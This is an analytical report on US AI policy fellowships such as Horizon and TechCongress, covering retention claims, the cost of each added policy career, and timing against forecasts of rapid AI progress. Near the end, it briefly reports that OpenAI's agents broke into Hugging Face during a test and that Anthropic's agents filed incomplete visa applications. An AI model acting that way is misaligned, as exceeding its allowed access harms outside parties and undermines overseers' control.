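The reported share of Horizon fellows who stay in policy or public service has changed over time. When the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed. In a job advert in early 2026, Horizon claimed only "a large majority". In its call for 2027 fellows, reprinted by Binghamton University, it put the share at over 90%.

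The fall from 100% is not a sign of trouble, because the early figure covered only the first people to finish and a single departure would have lowered it. Horizon does not say how many alumni the newer figure covers. But it had placed just over 80 people by early 2026, some of whom were still in their placements, so probably fewer than ten alumni had left the field.

Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, told Roll Call that two-thirds of its alumni move into public service and nonprofits. But in a job listing, TechCongress says that over two-thirds stay in the public sector, which would normally exclude nonprofits. TechCongress also reports that 35 (27%) of the 130 fellows it had placed by late 2025 became full-time congressional staff. If Moore is right, about 40% of alumni went to agencies, other public bodies or nonprofits.

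For comparison, the U.S. Digital Corps' *USDC Celebrates Third Anniversary* (2024) reports that 95% of its first group chose to stay in government. But Digital Corps fellows are already on the federal payroll, whereas Horizon fellows have to find a new employer.

| Programme | Share who stayed | What counts as staying | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, per Founders Pledge | 100% | Policy and public service roles | Fellows who had finished, when 50+ had been placed |
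| Horizon, 2026 | Over 90% | Full-time roles in policy and government | Alumni, number not given |
| TechCongress, per Roll Call | Two-thirds | Public service and nonprofits | Graduates, number not given |
| TechCongress, job listing | Over two-thirds | Public sector | Fellows, number not given |
| TechCongress, 2025 | 27% | Full-time congressional staff | 130 fellows placed |
| US Digital Corps, 2024 | 95% | Careers in government | First group, number not given |

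The programmes counted these people themselves, and Founders Pledge presumably got its figure from Horizon. The figures don't show how long people stayed. Victoria Houed, for example, moved from TechCongress to the Commerce Department, where she worked on AI policy, and then spent 2025 helping to start a nonprofit that tries to make government more effective. She fits Moore's description throughout, even after she left the public sector.

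The figures also don't show how many alumni joined AI companies. Up to a third of TechCongress's alumni could have done so. Horizon's 90% figure doesn't provide a similar upper limit, because it may include alumni who work on policy at AI companies. Horizon could address critics' worries about people moving between government and the industry by publishing a list of its alumni's current employers.

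The AAAS uses looser measures. It reports on its alumni page that 76% of former fellows continued to advocate for specific policy, which a professor can do without returning to government. Serena Booth, one of the six AI fellows of 2023, became an assistant professor at Brown University. She writes in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* that her year in the Senate influences her research. Kiri Wagstaff went back to Oregon State University, where she advises the libraries on AI. She also sits on the US policy committee of a professional association for AI researchers.

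### What named fellows worked on

Wagstaff's year in Senator Mark Kelly's office produced one of the best-documented pieces of work by an AI fellow. She helped draw up a list of ideas for AI bills, and Kelly said which he preferred. One of the ideas became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would require the Commerce Department to write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and to run a public campaign. The department would also produce guidance on uses of AI such as personal finance and healthcare. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff says she worked with a team to research and draft the bill and to find supporters in both chambers.

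Kelly and Mike Rounds introduced the bill on July 30, 2024, shortly before her fellowship ended. A House version followed in September. In May 2025 the senators combined it with another AI education bill and reintroduced it. In a February 2026 talk, Wagstaff did not list it among the AI measures that had passed.

Kelly would probably have worked on some AI bill without Wagstaff, since he had taken an AI specialist into his office, but he might not have chosen consumer education. That was a natural subject for her because she had been teaching a course on machine learning. Other senators had written a similar bill, so the idea would have reached the Senate anyway. Wagstaff probably improved Kelly's draft and helped him start on it earlier.

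Lars Erik Schonander was a fellow with the Senate Small Business Committee when it wrote proposals on research funding for small firms. The committee would have written them without a fellow, because the funding programme needed renewing. Schonander may have improved the proposals, but he does not say which parts were his.

Houed helped write an antitrust report on digital markets while she worked in the Speaker's office. This was apparently the House Judiciary Committee antitrust subcommittee's report, which TechCongress' *Our Impact* lists as an achievement. The subcommittee had its own staff and would surely have finished the report without her, but her technical knowledge could have made its account of the companies more accurate. Comparing drafts would show whether it did.

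B Cavello worked on algorithmic accountability (making companies answerable for automated decisions) for Senator Ron Wyden in 2021. Lacey Strahm worked on national data privacy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022. TechCongress invited both back in 2026 to teach new fellows about how their work had gone. Wyden's office had permanently hired an earlier TechCongress fellow by 2018, so it was already interested in technology and may already have had enough expertise. Privacy was also a large enough issue for Strahm's committee to pursue without a fellow.

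The closest thing to an example from an agency involves export controls. According to the Washington Examiner, the Horizon fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security studied whether these controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology. The bureau would have administered export controls without him, but it might not have studied that question. The newspaper does not connect his research to any rule.

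TechCongress makes two larger claims without naming the fellows involved. It says its fellows helped organise the Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and credits them with "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. Senators had plenty of reason to question Altman after ChatGPT came out, so a fellow probably affected the questions more than the decision to hold a hearing. The claim about the Xinjiang law is harder to believe without details, because passing a law takes the votes of hundreds of members and the work of many staff.

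Bills and hearings are also a poor guide to fellows' daily work. Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, asked ten fellows which tools they had used. Seven had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six on hearings, five on meetings in the office, and only two on bills. Fellows and their supervisors found the meetings especially useful because a technologist could tell when a visiting lobbyist's claims made no sense.

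Some of this work leaves no public record. One of Shorr's fellows called other congressional offices to talk them out of technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes succeeded. The public record may therefore understate what fellows accomplish, even though the programmes exaggerate their own part in the famous cases.

Shorr attributed the decision to take a fellow to the member's committee assignments in seven of the ten offices. Those offices already had technology issues to deal with, and would have dealt with them somehow even without a fellow.

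### What the evaluations looked at

Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, interviewed several current and former fellows and several people in Washington policy. The fellows all said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Founders Pledge still concluded that it was too early to judge with confidence the fellowship's effect on careers.

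The fellows' answers are relevant because the fellows know better than anyone what else they were considering. But people tend to credit a programme that selected them, paid them and introduced them to their employer. Founders Pledge does not say how it chose its interviewees, and it did not report talking to rejected applicants, who could have said what they did instead.

Shorr's evaluation of TechCongress was more detailed. He interviewed seven supervisors as well as the ten fellows, though he had no comparison group. He and Moore used the project to study what makes a fellow effective. Unlike an ordinary evaluator, he did not try to judge performance or look for weaknesses, and he put his suggestions for the organisation in a separate confidential report.

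Shorr found that fellows could take on serious work within about two months. One fellow admitted that at first "I probably created more work for them", because colleagues had to correct his work. Another, who had more policy experience than most, thought he succeeded because he was an activist rather than because he was an engineer. His view complicates the case for a programme built on technical knowledge, although Shorr points out that too few technologists have political experience to fill a class.

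Evidence from older science fellowships is similar. *Understanding the outcomes and impacts from PhD policy fellowship schemes*, a University of Southampton review of placements in the UK Parliament, found that they can change the course of some students' careers. It did not show how often this happens or what the other students would have done without a placement.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

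A high retention rate can result from careful selection rather than from the fellowship itself, a problem researchers call selection bias. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, says in Schneider's *Doing Big Things in Policy* that the programme tries to select for "public service motivation and ambition". Many people chosen this way would probably end up in public service even without the fellowship.

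The AAAS's first AI group shows how strong the bias can be. Three of its six members had already worked in government or on AI governance: Soribel Feliz at the State Department, Rebecca Voglewede at one of the National Institutes of Health, and Eoghan Stafford at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. If these three had stayed in policy afterwards, the fellowship could not be credited with bringing them into the field, though it may have brought them to Congress.

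Linos and colleagues dealt with much of this problem by comparing fellows with finalists who reached the last stage of selection but did not get an offer or a placement. They followed 2,141 people from 17 yearly cohorts in Foster America, Govern For America, the Presidential Management Fellows Program and the Public Rights Project. They used a workforce database built from public professional profiles, which covered each person's work history for up to ten years before they applied and up to nine years after.

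The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the share of each group working in government changed, then subtracted the finalists' change from the fellows'. This cancels out any fixed difference between the groups, such as lifelong interest in public service, that might have made fellows more likely than finalists to work in government even before they applied.

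The first-year gap of 30 points later shrank but lasted at least eight years. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed, so the programmes mainly changed where people worked. Among finalists, 57% also worked in government at some point afterwards. The journal version, by Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025), appeared in *Public Administration Review*.

The method cannot remove every difference. If selectors picked the finalists who had recently become most determined to work in government, the study's estimate of the fellowship's effect would include some of the effect of that determination. A finalist may also have dropped out of matching because a better job came up elsewhere.

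Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the main obstacle for young people seems to be access to government, not lack of motivation. A fellowship replaces dozens of slow applications with one and gives people a group of peers and some prestige. Horizon and TechCongress offer the same things, which is a reason to expect them to have some effect too.

The effect could be quite different in size for AI policy fellowships. The four programmes in the study mostly served people early in their careers, and the researchers counted any job in federal, state or local government. AI engineers have much better-paid alternatives, so fewer might enter government without a fellowship, and the effect could be larger. But someone who already cares about AI policy can apply to several fellowships, and a person Horizon rejects may get in through AAAS or TechCongress, so the effect could also be smaller.

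Horizon could easily run a similar study, since it knows who its finalists were and could look up their current jobs. Its 2026 class of 35 would be nearly large enough. If 90% of fellows and 60% of an equal number of comparable finalists went into policy, a study of that size would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 90% and 80%, Horizon would need about 200 people in each group for the same chance, and it would take years to have that many fellows.

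### The cost of one extra career

A fellowship's retention rate can overstate how many policy careers it caused, because some fellows would have entered policy anyway. If 90 of every 100 alumni stay in policy, and 60 of the 100 would have entered it without the fellowship, the programme added 30 careers. The 60 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for an AI fellowship.

The cost is easier to estimate. A standard 2027 Horizon fellow will receive $130,000 in salary, $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. That comes to at most $153,000 for a year, or $15.3 million for 100 fellows. The cost of each added career is

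cost per fellow ÷ (share who stay − share who would have entered anyway),

which in this case is $153,000 ÷ (0.90 − 0.60), or $510,000.

| Would have entered policy anyway, out of 100 | Careers added | Cost of each added career |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | $306,000 |
| 50 | 40 | $382,500 |
| 60 | 30 | $510,000 |
| 70 | 20 | $765,000 |
| 80 | 10 | $1,530,000 |

Raising the assumption from 60 to 80 triples the cost, although the retention rate for alumni is 90% in every row. A donor who knows only that rate therefore knows little about what the money achieved.

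The $510,000 estimate leaves out Horizon's spending on staff, training and recruitment. Open Philanthropy's grant for the first class, which covered some of those costs, came to about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. At that rate, each of the 30 added careers would cost about $638,000. If Horizon paid for every fellow to stay a second year, the $510,000 would roughly double.

The 57% of finalists in the study and the 60 in the example measure different things, so one doesn't confirm the other. The 57% had worked in government at least once over several years, while Horizon's 90% also includes policy jobs outside government. The study's estimate of 30 points is a better guide because it is already a difference between two groups. Dividing $153,000 by 0.30 again gives $510,000, which assumes that AI fellowships work about as well as the four in the study.

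The calculation also leaves out displacement, which happens when a fellow takes a job that someone else would have filled. An office with a vacancy for a legislative assistant will hire somebody, so when it hires a former fellow, the public gains only the difference between the fellow and the next-best applicant. If the next-best applicant would have been just as good in half of the 30 cases, the programme added 15 careers, at $1.02 million each.

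Fellows who cost Congress nothing could also discourage it from hiring its own staff. Kevin Kosar, who wants Congress to hire its own experts, told Transformer that the fellowships are especially valuable if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. The 35 TechCongress fellows who became congressional staff are an encouraging sign, but some may have filled ordinary vacancies. Fellows are less likely to displace staff on House committees during the fellowship itself, because a committee at its staff ceiling could not have hired anyone else.

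Fellowships can draw talent away from other sectors. In the study by Linos and colleagues, finalists were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, and 6 points more likely to work for private firms such as software companies and banks. When a researcher leaves a university for a fellowship, government gains an expert, but the university loses a teacher and perhaps some research on AI.

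In the other direction, the calculation assigns the whole cost to fellows' later careers and counts the fellowship year as worth nothing, though the same $153,000 also gives a host office a year of full-time work. Wagstaff would count as a failure in the table because she returned to a university, but Kelly's office could still reintroduce her bill the following year.

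## Whether the placements fit rapid AI progress

Specialists are most useful during rapid AI progress if they arrive before the important decisions, have the authority to affect them, know the current technology and keep their posts when the government changes. Horizon's next class will start work in summer 2027, around the time some forecasters expect AI systems to outperform human AI researchers. Senior officials and company heads made the main publicly known decisions on AI in summer and autumn 2026, and most of their advisers are unknown.

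### One class on the calendar

Applications for Horizon's 2027 class closed on August 30, 2026. According to the call reprinted by Binghamton University, Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, train the fellows from January to March 2027 and match them with hosts in April and May. Most placements start in the summer. A one-year term renewed once would end around mid-2029, 34 months after the application deadline.

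One measure of AI progress over such a period is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. An older METR estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. The table extends both rates.

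| Stage of the 2027 class | Months after the deadline | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement starts, mid-2027 | 10 | 6 times | 3 times |
| One-year placement ends, mid-2028 | 22 | 45 times | 9 times |
| Two-year placement ends, mid-2029 | 34 | 360 times | 29 times |

The 34 months contain about eight doublings at the faster rate and five at the slower. If the best AI system could complete a task that takes a person eight hours when applications closed, the faster rate would extend that to almost a year and a half by mid-2029, and the slower rate to about six weeks. These are extrapolations, and nobody knows whether either rate will hold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

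In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark and real jobs are messier. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If the rate on the longer tasks rose steadily, it reached 23% in about three months. At that low success rate, the length of task the agents could do therefore doubled at least as fast as in METR's four-month estimate.

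The speed of progress depends partly on how reliable the work must be. A hacker who can try repeatedly may need an agent that succeeds only one time in four, while a benefits office needs one that rarely makes a mistake. Government may therefore have to deal with dangerous uses of AI well before it can rely on AI for its own work.

### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. One of the paper's models gives a median date of February 2027, when Horizon's fellows will be in training. A simpler extrapolation gives July or September, around the time most fellows start work. The other simple methods give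 dates from late 2027 to mid-2028.

The group published its forecast in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Its main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check that judgement.

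Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. If he is right, the 2027 class could arrive too late to influence the first rules on automated research but still have years of important policy work ahead.

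Other forecasters expect general AI only around 2050. If they are right, a ten-month wait hardly matters, because more than 20 years would remain after the 2027 class finished. The programmes' retention rates would matter far more than their start dates, since fellows who left after two years would have been out of government for decades when the largest decisions were made.

### Faster ways in

Some fellowships move much faster than Horizon's main programme. In 2023 the AAAS put out a call for AI fellows, and they started six weeks later. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which closed to applicants on July 22, 2026, places people in executive branch offices "as soon as possible", according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). Horizon wants recruits who can do useful work from their first day and encourages former government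 staff to apply.

Rapid Response fellows with roughly two to six years' experience earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, compared with $130,000 for a standard 2027 fellow. Senior fellows, who typically have 10 to 15 years' experience, start at $250,000. The Rapid Response programme doesn't cover Congress. It also prefers people who have held a security clearance, because they can start sooner, which could exclude or delay many people who have only worked for AI companies.

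The federal government announced its own route, the US Tech Force, at the end of 2025. Nearly 30 companies can place about 1,000 of their employees in federal departments for two years each, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. That is more than ten times the number of fellows Horizon had placed by early 2026. In June 2026, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand the scheme's hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

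The Tech Force could add technical staff much faster than the fellowships. But cybersecurity specialists might not help an office that writes AI policy, and staff from AI companies could face the same conflicts of interest as AAAS fellows funded by companies.

### Who decided in 2026

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. Their letter pointed out that OpenAI did not learn of the attack for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

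The members already had dozens of bipartisan bills on AI oversight, security and transparency. But Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the House left a day early for a recess that was due to last through the midterm elections. More technical staff might have improved the bills but could not have made the Speaker schedule a vote.

One of the ten, Lori Trahan, was hosting a TechCongress fellow, but nothing public shows whether the fellow worked on the letter. Staff who draft such letters don't sign them, so even an important contribution could be invisible.

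On September 29 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes internal and external reviews of their work, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that President Trump had hosted executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang at lunch. Speaker Johnson also took part in the talks. Officials or fellows may have helped draft the text, but these accounts name only politicians and company heads.

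**The Super Intelligence Force.** On October 4 Trump put four senior officials in charge of coordinating federal work on AI. They report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The career details below come from Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

| Leader | Post in October 2026 | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, head | Director of National Intelligence | Federal prosecutor in New York; chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission |
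| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Virginia's solicitor general; chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Chief business officer at Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of OPM | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

All four went to law school, and none came from an AI fellowship. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He had been director of national intelligence for only two months. Kupor's place on the Force could help the talent pipelines, because his agency controls direct-hire authority and was already expanding the Tech Force.

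Trump named no staff below the four leaders in his announcement. Binghamton University lists Michael's department among those where Horizon alumni have found jobs, so a former fellow could be advising him. But Michael has called effective altruism dangerous, and may be wary of Horizon alumni because the programme has ties to it.

Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a related task force at the Justice Department in an October 13 memo. He or two senior deputies chair it, and the FBI and several legal divisions send representatives, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force will also write guidance on prosecuting AI crimes and comment on proposed laws, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. These duties give lawyers already in the department an advantage over a newly arrived engineer.

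None of these accounts shows a current or former AI fellow making a decision. They also can't show whether a fellow advised the people who made the decisions, because internal memos are private. Senate offices must report workers paid by outside sources, so the public could check whether Josh Hawley, who led a Senate investigation of the attack, had one on his staff. The report would still not reveal what that person advised.

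The link between technical work and the head of government was much clearer in Britain, where Jade Leung advised the Prime Minister while she was the AI institute's chief technology officer.

### Surviving a change of power

A placement from mid-2027 to mid-2029 would span a presidential election. A new Congress takes office on January 3, 2029 and a new president on January 20, when the fellow would have about five months left. A fellow on a committee could lose their host if the majority changes, as Republican committee staff may in January 2027. In an agency, the new leadership could want different advice.

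Horizon pays its fellows, so a cut to an agency's budget does not end their salary, as it could for a federal recruit. But a fellow still needs an office that wants the help. The annual renewal is a natural time for Horizon to move a fellow whose host has lost power.

Senior officials working on AI have not stayed long either. Chris Fall left the US institute after three months, a shorter stay than a one-year fellowship, though he had far more authority than a fellow would.

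Staff can also stay on when the body they work for closes. The Justice Department's first AI task force, announced in January 2026, lasted about nine months before Blanche's task force replaced it and took over its staff and open cases. The staff kept their work because the department still needed it. The Super Intelligence Force is less secure. President Trump created it without an act of Congress, so a later president could close it, and its main task so far is a set of recommendations due early in 2027.

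### The case for placing people early

Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, who once worked in the White House on a fellowship, told Schneider that newcomers can learn a technical subject surprisingly quickly, but that learning how to get a measure into the annual defence bill, for example, takes time. In the same conversation, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said its programmes aim to build communities of people who want careers in public service. On this view, government should recruit early because relationships and procedural skill take longest to acquire.

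Garg also described policy victories that came after years of apparent failure, when an opponent left government. Only people still working on the issue could take advantage of the departure.

Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar argument about crises. He thinks the days and weeks after a serious AI incident could be the most important in AI policy, because politicians might suddenly be 10 or 100 times more willing to act. He therefore wants some people to gain experience and build relationships now, and many to draft legislation before the next crisis, while there's time to do it well.

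The Super Intelligence Force shows how little time a crisis might leave. It had 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. If a fellowship had started recruiting on October 4 and moved as fast as the AAAS did in 2023, its fellows would have started work after 42 days. If they then needed two months to take on serious work, as Shorr's TechCongress fellows did, they would have been fully useful after about 102 days, with only 18 of the 120 left. Specialists already in post could have helped from the start.

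Career length matters for the same reason. If a major shock had a 30% chance of happening in any year, a one-year fellow would have a 30% chance of being in post for one, compared with 51% for someone who stayed two years and 97% for someone who stayed ten. The 30% is only an assumption, but a programme that prepares people for a crisis gains a lot if they stay in government.

Horizon recruits people for these careers and 80,000 Hours advises people on them, so neither is a neutral judge. Being in government also doesn't guarantee a role when a crisis comes. The House members who signed the September letter had AI experience and several bills to choose from, but still could not get a vote. Wiblin himself expects that after a severe shock, the typical legislator in the debate would know less about AI and the public would be far more involved. Careful drafts might then lose to simpler, harsher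 ones.

Preparation could still help, because legislators who know little about AI have to rely on others for legislative text. For instance, a simple ban on "superhuman AI" would need a definition that a regulator could apply. A specialist who had the relevant committee's trust and had written a definition before the shock would have an advantage over someone who started afterward.

### The case against

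**Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly.** Lifland and colleagues study AI progress for a living, yet METR's November findings surprised them. Their most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is. A fellow who applied in August 2026 will start work about ten months later, and may spend those months finishing another job.

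People outside AI companies also find it hard to keep up with AI progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for three models better than any the public had seen, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI). A researcher who leaves an AI company for Congress will probably lose access to such models immediately. Government testing institutes with early access can keep their staff better informed, although companies can withdraw that access.

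Garg's point about learning quickly is a partial reply. A fellow can read about a new model in a week, and the ability to judge a test stays useful much longer than knowledge of any one model. For example, a committee might need someone to explain that Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration is in benchmark scores, and why its models may not be improving twice as fast at every kind of work. The reply applies better to fellows who understand how to evaluate AI than to those who mainly know a particular model.

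AI could also take over part of a fellow's work. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That would include writing memos and checking bills, and it could happen six months into a 2027 placement. But the latest evidence shows large gaps in what models can do. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Advising a senator depends heavily on that sort of judgement and on the senator's trust.

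Junior posts carry little authority, and Horizon has responded by recruiting more senior people. Its 2027 fellowship has a new level for people with about 12 or more years of experience, who may advise senior decision-makers or lead areas of work. Its Rapid Response Fellowship offers a similar level. Both levels are too new to show whether agencies will give these fellows real responsibility.

Junior staff can also rise to senior posts. Andrew Ferguson was a Republican lawyer on the Senate Judiciary Committee and worked for McConnell before he reached the Federal Trade Commission and the Super Intelligence Force. However, he rose through law and politics, not technical knowledge, and his route took years. Many current fellows could follow it if general AI arrives around 2050, but almost none will have time if AI automates AI research in 2027. In that case, the argument for junior fellowships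 depends on what fellows can do as advisers.

A few senior officials made the decisions in 2026, but they still need people to work out the details. Clayton wants a system for companies to report AI incidents and is considering making the reports mandatory. Someone must decide what counts as an incident and how soon a company must report it. In one case Clayton cited, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, according to MeriTalk. A rule broad enough to cover that could also produce thousands of trivial reports. An official with no technology background would benefit from an adviser who knew how companies monitor their agents.

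If government lacks AI specialists, companies can supply the advice. ETV Bharat reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, advises Trump on AI. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need. A specialist inside government could at least check Huang's advice.

Specialists placed in government may still be unable to influence the larger choices. Clayton told CNBC in September that no American should think a pause in AI development was a good strategy, and Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". A trusted specialist might persuade Clayton to change the deadline for reporting an incident, but would be far less likely to persuade the president to slow AI development.
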